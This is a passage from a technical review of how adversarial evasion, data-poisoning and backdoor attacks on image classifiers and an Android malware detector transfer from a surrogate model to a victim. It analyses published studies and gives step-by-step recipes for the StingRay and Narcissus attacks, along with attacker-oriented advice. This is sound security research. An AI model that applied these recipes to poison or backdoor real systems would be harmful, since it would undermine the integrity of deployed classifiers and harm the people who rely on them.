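In the evasion experiment on handwritten eights and nines, Demontis and colleagues gave the surrogate and the victim 5,900 different images each and compared models of the same type trained on the two sets. Linear support vector machines (SVMs) separate two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. Two complex linear SVMs had a gradient alignment of only 0.14, while two simple ones reached 0.88. For small neural networks, the figures were 0.65 for complex models and 0.80 for simple ones. Disjoint data alone can therefore remove most of the alignment or very little of it, depending on how the models were regularised.

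Attack success followed the same pattern. With a perturbation length of 2, attacks computed on the simple SVM produced an average error of 69% across all victims, compared with 22% for those computed on the complex SVM. Attacks computed on the simple SVM still produced 64% error when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate data, about 1,180 images. Averaging gradients over several surrogates also helps transfer, but Demontis and colleagues point out that one strongly regularised surrogate has a similar effect and needs less computation.

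### When the gradient runs through training

The linear estimate has the same form for poisoning, but g and ĝ must now describe how changing the poison affects the attacker's objective through the victim's training.

Let L be the victim's training loss, including the poison x_p, and let A be the attacker's objective, such as the loss on a set of clean images. When training has finished, the gradient of L with respect to the parameters is zero. If the attacker alters x_p slightly, the parameters must shift so that this gradient is zero again:

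$$\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x_p}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta^2L=0$$

Solving for the shift in the parameters and multiplying by the gradient of A gives the poisoning gradient:

$$g_p=-\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L\big)\big(\nabla_\theta^2L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$$

The first factor describes how a change in the poison pushes the parameters. The middle factor, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, describes how easily the parameters move in each direction, given the loss on the whole training set. The last factor gives the change in parameters that would help the attacker most.

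In evasion, the victim's training data affects the gradient only by determining the parameters θ. In poisoning, it also affects the middle factor of the gradient, because the training loss is a sum over all the examples. So even when the attacker should change the same parameters in two models, the poison may need to change differently for each.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the poison has two pixels, each of which affects a different parameter with equal strength. Both models have the same gradient of A, (3, 4). In the victim's training loss, the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, so the first moves more easily. Dividing by the curvatures gives a poisoning gradient of (3, 1). If the attacker's data gives the opposite curvatures, 4 and 1, the surrogate's poisoning gradient is (0.75, 4). The alignment between the two poisoning gradients is only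 0.49.

Convex Polytope and the other feature-matching attacks do not compute this gradient. They avoid the middle factor by targeting the victim's features, so they depend instead on the surrogate and victim having similar feature extractors.

### Poisoned digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested the poisoning version on the same eights and nines, using 500 training images and adding up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the final training set. This was an availability attack, quite different from the clean-label attacks on Maria's photograph, because the poisons started with flipped labels and had no strict limit on visible change. The surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers, each in a simple and a complex version. The victims also included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

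The team then repeated the experiment on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of famous people. The classifier trained on 300 photographs to distinguish one person from five others. The table gives test errors for some of the victims with 20% poisons.

| Data and victim | No poisons | Poisons from simple logistic surrogate | Poisons from complex linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
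| Digits, complex linear SVM | 4% | 40% | 29% |
| Digits, random forest | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Digits, neural network without regularisation | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 4% | 3% | 11% |
| Faces, complex linear SVM | 14% | 46% | 47% |
| Faces, random forest | 21% | 30% | 24% |
| Faces, neural network without regularisation | 16% | 33% | 24% |
| Faces, convolutional network | 26% | 36% | 33% |

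Simple surrogates had worked best for evasion. For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues conclude that the surrogate should match the victim's complexity, because matched models have better-aligned gradients and similar local optima. The one exception they name is simple logistic and ridge surrogates, whose poisons transferred well to linear victims of either complexity. In the first row of the table, the poisons from the simple logistic surrogate even did more damage than a white-box attack, which produced an error of 34%. A smooth surrogate can lead the optimiser to a better solution than the victim's own loss, which is more irregular.

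Variance mattered less here than alignment. Among the SVM surrogates for digits, those with higher variance actually transferred better.

On digits, neural networks resisted the poisons made with the simple logistic surrogate. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a large network can fit outlying examples without changing how it classifies the rest. But on faces, the same kind of surrogate raised a neural network's error from 16% to 33%. The face classifiers may have been easier to alter because they had only 300 training photographs and a higher error before poisoning.

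The linear estimate also predicted transfer less well for poisoning than for evasion. In an evasion experiment on Android malware, the correlation between gradient alignment and the share of the white-box effect that survived transfer was 0.69. In the poisoning experiments, it was 0.31 for both digits and faces.

Demontis and colleagues do not say how they drew the surrogate data, so it is unclear how far these poisoning results apply to disjoint data. Each surrogate type should reach the same solution whenever it trains on the same data with the same settings, so matching surrogates and victims would then have an alignment of 1. The reported values range from 0.36 to 0.93 for digits and from 0.18 to 0.83 for faces, which suggests that the training sets probably differed, though they may have overlapped.

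### Predictive patterns in the data

The derivation shows that aligned gradients lead to transfer, but not why two classifiers that share no images should have aligned gradients in the first place. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the reason lies in the data. They use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is clearly above zero. It is robust if the agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation:

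$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. For instance, many of Peter's photographs might carry a faint texture from his camera. Ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the name to lower the loss, whether or not a person could see it. Adding that texture to another photograph as a perturbation makes the network more likely to label it as Peter.

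Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features really carry information with a relabelling experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard data set.
2. For each training image, choose a new class t and add a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as t.
3. Label the altered image t. To a person, it still looks like the original class, so nearly every label appears wrong.
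4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained normally reached 95.3% accuracy. A network trained on the altered images reached 63.3% when the new classes were random, although guessing would give only 10%. A harder version of the experiment assigned the new classes by a fixed rule, for example by relabelling every dog as a cat. The visible shape of a dog then predicts "cat" in training, which lowers accuracy on the ordinary test images, but the network still reached 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

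The new network learned from perturbations computed on another network, so the experiment was a kind of poisoning. It is evidence that such perturbations can shape what a second network learns. But the poisoning was extreme, because every training image was altered and relabeled.

This may explain why perturbations transfer. If the camera texture is common in Peter's photographs generally, the face-recognition company's network and the attacker's surrogate can both learn it from different photographs of him. A perturbation that adds the texture then affects both networks. Ilyas and colleagues make this argument for classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution, but their supporting experiment varied the architecture. They trained five architectures on images made with a ResNet-50 network and relabelled using the fixed rule. Architectures that learned more from these images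 were also fooled more often by ordinary ResNet-50 attacks.

Shared features are probably only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Nakkiran of perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such perturbations adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of trained weights. An attacker averages out these blind spots by using many surrogates. Goh also objects that in the random version of the relabelling experiment, a little information about robust features leaks into the new labels, enough to account for a small part of the accuracy.

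### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Two networks can be vulnerable to the same perturbation even if their gradients differ. Many directions around any image raise the loss, and transfer requires only that some of them work on both networks. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many such directions there are by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each fool the network.

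Their method relies on a limit to how many mutually perpendicular directions can work as perturbations. A perturbation counts as working if it achieves at least a fraction α of the rise in loss that the gradient direction would give. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can do this, because the squares of their cosines with the gradient cannot add up to more than 1. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, the limit is 25 directions.

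For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions per image that fooled the first network, about 25 of which also fooled the second. A random mixture of the successful directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only about two of an average of 15 directions transferred. The shared space is much smaller for convolutional networks, the kind people use on images in practice, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

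The team also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. For a logistic model trained on digits, the boundary was about 4 units from a typical image in the direction of the nearest image of another class. In that direction, the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from the logistic model's. A perturbation that goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the victim's too.

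All these networks trained on the same data set. *PubDef* (2023) later looked for a shared subspace on CIFAR-10, using 264 perturbed versions of each test image made with different public models. For three randomly chosen images, it found some evidence that perturbations from robustly trained models lie in a few common directions. This is weak support, and applying the idea to networks trained on disjoint data is still an extrapolation.

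An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues gives a reason to expect transfer without shared examples. Using images of threes and sevens, they calculated the average image of each digit and moved each test image a fixed distance in the direction from its own class average towards the other. This required no surrogate. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. An attacker can estimate these averages from any decent sample of the same source. With 5,000 images, the typical error in a pixel's average is only about 1.4% of that pixel's natural spread.

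In a counterexample from the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial pattern to the images by giving the two central pixels opposite signs in threes and equal signs in sevens. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply pixels together, so it learns the pattern as a perfect predictor. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. Both models had the same training data, so even complete data overlap doesn't guarantee transfer if the models learn different patterns.

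### Similar responses, different features

Networks can respond similarly to changes in pixels without having similar internal features. This matters for attacks that place poisons around a target in feature space, because they depend on those features. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared evasion attacks on image classifiers that changed the pixels with ones that perturbed the network's activations at a chosen layer. Both fooled the network for which they were computed, but only the pixel attack transferred clearly to others. Using more networks to compute the activation attack did not seem to help. Attacks at the first layer occasionally transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' features had not yet diverged much.

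According to the paper's theoretical argument, strong transfer becomes exponentially less likely as the number of internal dimensions grows. Two networks can use the same information but arrange it along different axes, so a direction that represents "Peter" in one has no particular meaning in the other.

This doesn't rule out Convex Polytope or Bullseye Polytope. Those attacks change pixels, and each network computes its own features from them, so the axes need not match. But this does help explain the attacks' poor results with a single surrogate.

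### Should the surrogate be robust?

Adversarial training is a defence that perturbs the training images during learning, so that the network must classify them correctly despite the perturbation. This discourages the network from using non-robust features. Researchers disagree about whether it makes a network a better surrogate.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet and compared them with standard versions. Its transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each with standard and adversarial training. The perturbation limit was 16 out of 255. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks on 181 models, with limits of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Its defended models came from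 a public collection and used various defences.

The table's two middle columns give the average accuracy lost in the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues. Where the surrogate is defended, these figures are for a surrogate of medium robustness. The last column gives the accuracy that remained in the experiments by Awad and colleagues, so lower figures there mean better transfer.

| Surrogate → victim | CIFAR-10, points lost | ImageNet, points lost | ImageNet, accuracy left |
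|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 71.4 | 33.2 | 32.9% |
| Defended → standard | 20.9 | 8.2 | 26.6% |
| Standard → defended | 2.5 | 1.7 | 48.1% |
| Defended → defended | 9.0 | 4.2 | 13.2% |

Both teams found that defended surrogates work better against defended victims. Against standard victims, Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates did slightly better, while Fenaux and colleagues found that they did far worse.

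The difference in set-up may explain this. Awad and colleagues used only lightly robust surrogates, trained to withstand perturbations of 2 out of 255, and a large attack of 16. They argue that adversarial training makes networks rely on whole objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs, rather than on the texture of its feathers, and that many networks share these broader features. A limit of 16 may be enough to disturb these features. A limit of 4 or 8 probably isn't, and an attack on a standard victim then does better by changing fine textures, which a strongly robust surrogate largely ignores.

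Fenaux and colleagues also reported that a surrogate's degree of robustness is not correlated with transfer, but they tested only ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates against other defended models. The correlations for the nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With ten surrogates, values of that size are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The finding doesn't contradict Awad and colleagues, who compared defended surrogates with standard ones.

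The safest advice for an attacker is to train the surrogate the way the victim probably trains. Demontis and colleagues recommend roughly the same for poisoning. However, both newer studies tested evasion, and in both, the surrogates and victims learned from the same standard data sets.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The linear estimate assumes that the victim's gradient stays the same along the whole perturbation, but in a deep network it may change within a short distance. Suppose the slope is 5 at the original image and falls steadily to −3 at a distance of 0.1. The average slope is then 1, so the loss rises by 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.5, even if the surrogate's gradient is perfectly aligned with the victim's at the original image.

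Poisoning adds a difficulty because its gradient depends on how training ends. The gradient calculation assumes that training reaches a definite minimum, that this minimum shifts smoothly when a poison point changes, and that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible. A regularised linear classifier meets these conditions. A deep network has many minima, often with flat directions that make the matrix non-invertible, and training may stop before it reaches any of them. Demontis and colleagues therefore used neural networks only as victims in their poisoning experiments, and described efficient availability attacks on them as an open problem.

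A deep network's parameters also depend on the random starting values and the order of the training images. Redrawing the training set is the main source of variation between surrogate and victim for a regularised linear classifier, but the ResNet-18 retest in *Bullseye Polytope* suggests that a new random start alone can make deep networks differ. An experiment that compares shared and disjoint data therefore has to use different random starts for the surrogate and victim in both cases, so that differences caused by the start are not attributed to the data.

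Finally, a targeted attack succeeds only if it raises the loss enough to move the target image across the decision boundary. If the attack on Maria's photograph needs a change in loss of 0.28, the surrogate in the first example succeeds with an alignment of 0.6, which changes the loss by 0.3, but fails with an alignment of 0.5, which changes it by 0.25. A modest fall in alignment can greatly reduce the success rate if many targets lie close to that threshold, but barely change it if they lie far from it.

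## How much success is lost when the surrogate shares no training examples with the victim?

Three teams have measured how much success an attacker loses when the surrogate shares no training examples with the victim. Two studied clean-label attacks on neural networks, both using the CIFAR-10 test with frogs and ships. The third studied attacks on a malware detector.

### Splitting CIFAR-10 in two

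In the standard frog test, the surrogates and the victims' feature extractors learn from the same 48,000 images, 4,800 from each class. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with surrogates that saw only the first 2,400 images of each class, then tried the poisons on three groups of victims:

- The extractors in one group had learned from images 2,401 to 4,800 of each class, so they shared nothing with the surrogates.
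- Those in another had learned from images 1,201 to 3,600, half of which the surrogates had also seen.
- Those in the last had learned from all 4,800, which includes everything the surrogates had seen and as many images again.

Zhu and colleagues call the last two arrangements 50% overlap. In both, the attacker holds half of the victim's images, but the victims in the last group have twice as much data. The attacker had 12 surrogates with four architectures, compared with 18 with six in the main test. All the victims kept their extractors frozen.

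Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, still worked on some victims when the surrogates shared none of their training examples. It transferred better to DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to SENet18 and MobileNetV2. The two more vulnerable networks both have high capacity, meaning they can fit more complicated patterns. Knowing the victim's architecture doesn't explain the difference, because the surrogates included DPN92 and SENet18 but neither of the other two.

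Zhu and colleagues suggest that high-capacity networks "overfit more to their training set". This makes sense if they mean the 500 fine-tuning images, which include the poisons. The attack needs the victim to learn the poisons' labels, which doesn't always happen. In the standard test with five poisons, *Bullseye Polytope* found that victims assigned only 84% of the poisons to the ship class after fine-tuning. If Zhu and colleagues mean the pretraining images, overfitting should hinder the attack, since an extractor that overfits images the attacker has never seen ought to be harder to predict. They did not test either explanation.

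*Bullseye Polytope* then ran a similar experiment with 18 surrogates and eight victims. This time the victims always trained on the first 2,400 images of each class, and the surrogates' data changed. The surrogates trained on images 2,401 to 4,800 for zero overlap and on images 1,201 to 3,600 for half overlap.

With no overlap between the surrogate's and victim's training data, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope both succeeded in about 20–25% of attempts, averaged over the victims. Bullseye Polytope improves on the older attack by placing the target at the centre of the poisons, but this brought almost no benefit here. With half overlap, Bullseye Polytope led by 5.8 percentage points on average over the whole run. Its lead grew to 8.6 points when it averaged the poisons' features over three random dropout draws per round, and to 9.3 points with five draws.

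The paper doesn't explain why the lead disappeared. Centring helps only against shifts within the few dimensions that the poisons span, so one possible explanation is that extractors trained on disjoint images shift the target much further in the other dimensions.

A success rate of 20–25% is still far above chance. Victims in the standard test classified about 92% of ordinary test images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would mistake fewer than 1% of frogs for ships without any poisoning. The victims in the overlap test had less pretraining data and were probably less accurate, but the difference would be far too small to explain a success rate of 20%.

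The rates are less precise than they look. Each average covers 50 frogs and eight victims, or 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. But the paper used the same 50 frogs against every victim, and if an attack using a given frog tends to succeed against all the victims when it succeeds against one, the standard error could be as high as 6 points. The paper also divided the images in only one way.

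### Comparing with the standard test

In the standard test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 47% of the time after 800 rounds with three dropout draws. The fall from 47% to 20–25% suggests that sharing no data with the victim's extractor cuts the attacker's success rate by about half. For Convex Polytope, which reached 37% after 800 rounds, the same calculation gives a loss of a third to a half.

However, these comparisons change more than the overlap. In the overlap test, the victims' and surrogates' extractors were both pretrained on 24,000 images instead of 48,000. An extractor with less data usually learns less accurate features, which may make the surrogates less useful for crafting poisons and the victims easier or harder to poison. Zhu and colleagues found that when the extractor is frozen, victims that generalise well are more vulnerable. This suggests that halving the data could have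 lowered the success rate even with complete overlap.

The half-overlap condition is a better control because it differs from the zero-overlap condition only in which images the surrogates learned from. The victims' extractors learned from the same images in both conditions, and the surrogates had the same number of images. The drop in Bullseye Polytope's lead is therefore good evidence that overlap matters, at least for that attack.

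Neither team tested a surrogate and a victim trained on the same 24,000 images. That experiment would show how much of the fall from 47% comes from the smaller data sets and how much from the missing overlap. It would also show whether an attacker who already has half of the victim's images gains much from the rest.

### What these tests leave easy

In the zero-overlap test, the attacker has none of the victim's pretraining images, but both sides' images come from the same curated collection, with the same ten classes in equal numbers and the same image size. The equivalent for the face-recognition company would be an attacker who has thousands of other photographs of the same people from the same upload service. The collection is also split by index number, so one half could still contain near-duplicates of images in the other.

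Both teams tested disjoint data only on victims with frozen feature extractors, not on victims that fine-tune the whole network. The attacker also kept the other advantages of the standard test, such as the generous limit on pixel changes.

The fine-tuning data gave the attacker less of an advantage, because the surrogates never trained on the victim's 500 fine-tuning images in any version of the test, including the standard one. The experiments therefore measure how much success the attacker loses by lacking the extractor's training data when it already lacks the clean data for the last layer.

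The average of 20–25% is again a poor guide to any one target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* compared targets on which Bullseye Polytope succeeded and failed against frozen extractors. It did not test disjoint data. Before poisoning, the network's average confidence in the attack class was 4.3% for targets on which the attack later succeeded and 0.1% for the others. For feature collision, the figures were 14.2% and 1.2%. An attacker who can use any frog image to get a ship classification can therefore look for one where the surrogates' confidence in the ship class is already slightly raised.

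### StingRay

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) studied attackers with partial knowledge. Their FAIL framework grades an attacker on features, algorithm, instances and leverage, so they could weaken one kind of knowledge or control at a time. They argue that gaps in the attacker's training data can make an attack look more effective on the surrogate than it is against the victim.

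To measure this, they designed StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack that works on several kinds of classifier. It follows these steps:

1. Train a surrogate on whatever examples the attacker has.
2. Pick a base example that belongs to the attack class and lies close to the target.
3. Change some of its features to resemble the target's.
4. Discard the new poison if it does too much damage to the surrogate's other predictions, since a defender might notice that.
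5. Add the poison to the surrogate's training data, retrain, and repeat until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the attacker reaches a maximum number of poisons.
6. Abandon the attack if the target still gets its true label or if the surrogate's overall performance has fallen too far.

Suciu and colleagues left out the fourth step when they compared attackers with different knowledge, so that it wouldn't affect the comparison.

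For images, they used a small CIFAR-10 network and changed the pixels to bring each poison closer to the target in the network's third convolutional layer. The victim had already trained on clean images and then updated all its layers on batches that contained the poisons. They tried batches of 32 with 4, 16 or 32 poisons and kept the number that worked best. This setup suits an attacker who can influence which examples go into a particular update, but few outsiders can poison half or all of a batch.

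The other main test was on Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests permission to read the user's contacts. The attacker wants Drebin to classify a particular malicious app as harmless. StingRay takes harmless apps and adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each, so that the detector learns to associate those features with harmless software. The attacker could add up to 425 such apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

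The attack works only if the altered apps are still labeled harmless. Suciu and colleagues built altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 made from apps that VirusTotal considered harmless, 89% kept a harmless label.

The next table gives the results for different training data, as percentages of the 100 attacks on the image classifier and the 1,717 on the malware detector. The "both" column gives the success rate for an attacker who releases only the poisons that succeeded on the surrogate, and the last column gives the rate for one who releases them all.

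| Surrogate's training data | Works on surrogate | Works on both | Works on victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: all 50,000 of the victim's | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| Images: 70% of the victim's | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| Images: 80% of the victim's plus others, 45,000 in all | 82% | 69% | 74% |
| Images: 80% of the victim's plus others, 50,000 in all | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Malware: all 85,148 of the victim's apps | 50% | 50% | 50% |
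| Malware: 8,514 of the victim's apps | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Malware: 8,514 other apps | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| Malware: 43,865 other apps | 36% | 29% | 39% |

For images, attacks succeeded about as often when the attacker lacked 20% or 30% of the victim's examples. With 100 attacks per condition, each rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so the lowest figure in the last column, 68%, is consistent with no loss. Even the attacker with full knowledge succeeded less often on the victim than on the surrogate. The software processed examples in an unpredictable order, so two training runs on the same data produced different networks.

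Suciu and colleagues suggest that the rates in the fourth row are lower because an attacker with more images from outside the victim's training set is more likely to choose base images the victim doesn't have. StingRay's poisons resemble their base images, and base images that are also in the victim's training set reinforce the poisons' effect. The explanation is plausible, but the difference in rates is too small to confirm it.

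The image attackers all held at least 70% of the victim's examples, which is far from disjoint data, so their results don't conflict with the large fall in the frog test. The results suggest that an attacker with a leaked copy of most of the company's photographs would do nearly as well as one with all of them.

### Malware with no shared apps

The malware experiments did include disjoint data. In the last two rows of the table, the surrogate learned from apps from the same source as the victim's, but none of them were in the victim's training set. With 43,865 such apps, the attack would have worked on 39% of targets, compared with 50% for an attacker who had all the victim's data.

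The two surrogates trained on 8,514 apps allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the apps came from the victim's training set. The success rate was 27% with the victim's own apps and 24% with other apps, so the overlap added about three percentage points. Increasing the disjoint data from 8,514 apps to 43,865 added 15 points, raising the rate to 39%. In this system, the amount of data mattered much more than whether the victim had trained on the same examples. Quantity may also explain part of the remaining gap between 39% and 50%, since 43,865 apps is only about half the size of the victim's training set.

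This attacker could compute Drebin's features exactly because they come from a fixed list, so the missing data affected only the linear classifier. In the frog test, the attacker lacked the data used to train the feature extractor, and the loss was larger. This is consistent with the perfect score that Shafahi and colleagues achieved by knowing only the extractor. Lacking the extractor's training data probably reduces success more than lacking the last layer's, although nobody has compared the two within one system.

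Hiding the features protected Drebin better than hiding the apps. An attacker who had all the training apps but knew only 60% of the features succeeded on 13% of targets, and one who knew 20% succeeded on 5%. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping training data secret gives only limited protection.

The table also shows that success on the surrogate does not reliably predict success on the victim. With 8,514 disjoint apps, only about 40% of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the victim. With 43,865, about 80% did, but some attacks that failed on the surrogate worked on the victim. An attacker who released only the poisons that worked on the surrogate would have succeeded on 29% of targets instead of 39%.

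### Evasion with different data and classes

Suciu and colleagues also tested an evasion attack on handwritten digits, with very different results. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had the victim network's exact parameters. When the surrogate had trained on 70% of the victim's images, the attack fooled the surrogate 93% of the time but the victim only 18% of the time. Much of the drop from 80% to 18% may come from attacking a separately trained network rather than from the missing images. Testing a surrogate trained separately on all the victim's images would have settled this, but the team didn't include one.

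Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, examined evasion more systematically. Their example is a hospital that estimates patients' pain from their facial expressions. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool the system but couldn't query it in advance. They could collect their own photographs of faces, but these would differ from the hospital's, and the labels might too, because medicine has several ways of classifying pain.

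The study varied these two kinds of ignorance separately. Each model trained on half of the classes in a standard data set. The team set the percentage of classes that the surrogate and victim shared and the percentage of images they shared within those classes, each up to 100%. Every model trained on the same total number of images, so the effect of overlap was not mixed with the effect of training set size, as it is in the comparison with the standard frog test. The surrogate and victim had the same architecture.

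For each combination, the team computed perturbations on the surrogate and measured how far they reduced the victim's accuracy on the common classes. Any wrong answer counted as a success. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation limit of 0.3 is about 76 out of 255, three times the limit in the frog test. The table shows how success correlated with each kind of overlap.

| Data set | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
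|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two data sets with 100 classes, sharing more images clearly helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the surrogate and victim shared no images than when they shared all of them. Sharing more classes helped the attacker on three data sets but hurt on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals. Results for individual combinations were also irregular. On Mini-ImageNet, attacks with half of the classes and three quarters of the images shared lowered accuracy by 35 points, more than any neighbouring combination.

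A correlation shows how consistently two things rise together, but not by how much. The correlation for CIFAR-100 could be 0.81 whether removing all the shared images lowered the attack's success rate by 5 points or 50. Overlap in classes and overlap in images are also not fully independent in this design. If the models share only two of their 50 classes, even "100% shared data" means 96% of each model's classes contain no shared images.

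The team repeated each combination five times with different random choices. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the results varied more when the models had fewer classes in common. Some of this variation probably comes from the measurement. With two shared classes, the result depends heavily on which two they are, and the team can test only on images from those classes (200 images in CIFAR-100). But an attacker with one chance still has to plan for a poor result, even if the average is high.

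When the team adversarially trained both the surrogate and the victim on Mini-ImageNet, the victims were unexpectedly less accurate under attack than ordinary ones in most cases, by as much as 5.9 points. The gap was largest when the models shared few classes. Because both models were trained this way, the experiment can't show whether the defence weakened the victims or strengthened the attacks.

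### Estimating a lower bound

Richards and colleagues then changed the attack to make its success more predictable. An ordinary evasion attack often causes whichever mistake is easiest to cause, such as making one breed of dog look like another. If the victim has no class for the second breed, that perturbation may achieve nothing.

The masked attack prevents the optimiser from relying on any one class. At each step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's class scores and computes the perturbation from the rest. It does this with 100 different selections and averages the results. The perturbation therefore has to work against many possible sets of classes, one of which may resemble the victim's.

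On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this attack's success rate hardly depended on how many classes the surrogate and victim shared, but it rose steadily with the proportion of images they shared. Success should therefore be lowest when the two models have few classes and no images in common. An attacker can reproduce these conditions by splitting the available data and training a surrogate on one part and a simulated victim on the other. Attacking the simulated victim then gives an estimate of the lowest success rate to expect, with less than a twentieth of the work of testing every combination.

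This lower bound is an empirical pattern and could fail for a new data set. The published masked results cover CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and a small part of ImageNet, where each combination had only one run. They do not include CIFAR-10, where the ordinary attack was less successful when more images were shared. The bound also assumes that the real victim resembles the pretend one in architecture and data source.

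We can't determine from these results how much success a poisoner loses. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary evasion attack did better without shared images, while the polytope attacks did much worse without them than in the standard test. We can't explain the contrast because the experiments differ in too many ways, including the networks, the number of classes and the attacker's goal.

The masking has no direct use in Convex Polytope or Bullseye Polytope, because those attacks match features and don't use the class scores, but a poisoner could still use a pretend victim. StingRay's results show that it is risky to judge poisons by the surrogate that helped to make them. Training several pretend victims on held-back data, with the poisons included, would give a fairer estimate of the poisons' success. That estimate would still be too optimistic if the real victim's data came from somewhere else, because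 the surrogate and the pretend victims would all have been trained on the attacker's own collection.

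## What if the surrogate's data comes from another source or has other classes?

In the frog and malware experiments, the attacker had fresh examples from the victim's source, but an outsider may have much less. Suppose Peter himself is the attacker. He can upload photographs of his face to the face-recognition company, but he has no pictures of its other customers and doesn't know who they are, so he has to train his surrogate on photographs of strangers from the web.

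Two teams designed backdoor attacks for roughly this kind of attacker, one against image classifiers and the other against models that process computer code.

### Narcissus

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker has examples of the attack class and knows the general task, such as face recognition, but not the victim's other classes. The attacker also collects public images that are related to the task but belong to none of the victim's classes.

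The attack looks for a single perturbation that makes the surrogate more confident that each photograph of Peter shows Peter:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_a}\ell(x+\delta,\,y_a;\hat\theta)$$

Here D_a is the attacker's collection of Peter's photographs, y_a is the label "Peter", θ̂ is the surrogate's parameters, and ε is the limit on the change to each pixel. The perturbation δ pushes images further into the class they already belong to, unlike an evasion attack, which pushes an image out of its class. The same δ has to work on every photograph in D_a, and it becomes the backdoor's trigger. The formula has no inner training problem, so the attacker never has to calculate how the poisons will change the victim's parameters.

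The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the public images, then fine-tune it for five rounds on the images of the attack class. The public images teach it general visual features, and the fine-tuning teaches it what distinguishes Peter.
2. Start with δ at zero. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, average it over a batch of Peter's photographs, take a step that lowers the loss, and clip the change to each pixel to 16 out of 255. Repeat this 1,000 times.
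3. Add δ to a few randomly chosen photographs of Peter and supply them to the victim with their correct labels.
4. Once the victim has trained its model, multiply δ by three and add it to any image that the model should identify as Peter.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with earlier clean-label backdoors, including Label-Consistent, which makes images harder to classify and then adds an arbitrary trigger to them, and Sleeper Agent, which attacks one source class at a time. The earlier attacks used surrogates trained on data from all the victim's classes. Every victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

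| Victim's data | Narcissus surrogate's public data | Poisons | Narcissus | Label-Consistent | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 3.21% | 6.00% |
| PubFig (83 public figures) | CelebA (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | Caltech-256 (objects) | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 1.72% | 4.00% |

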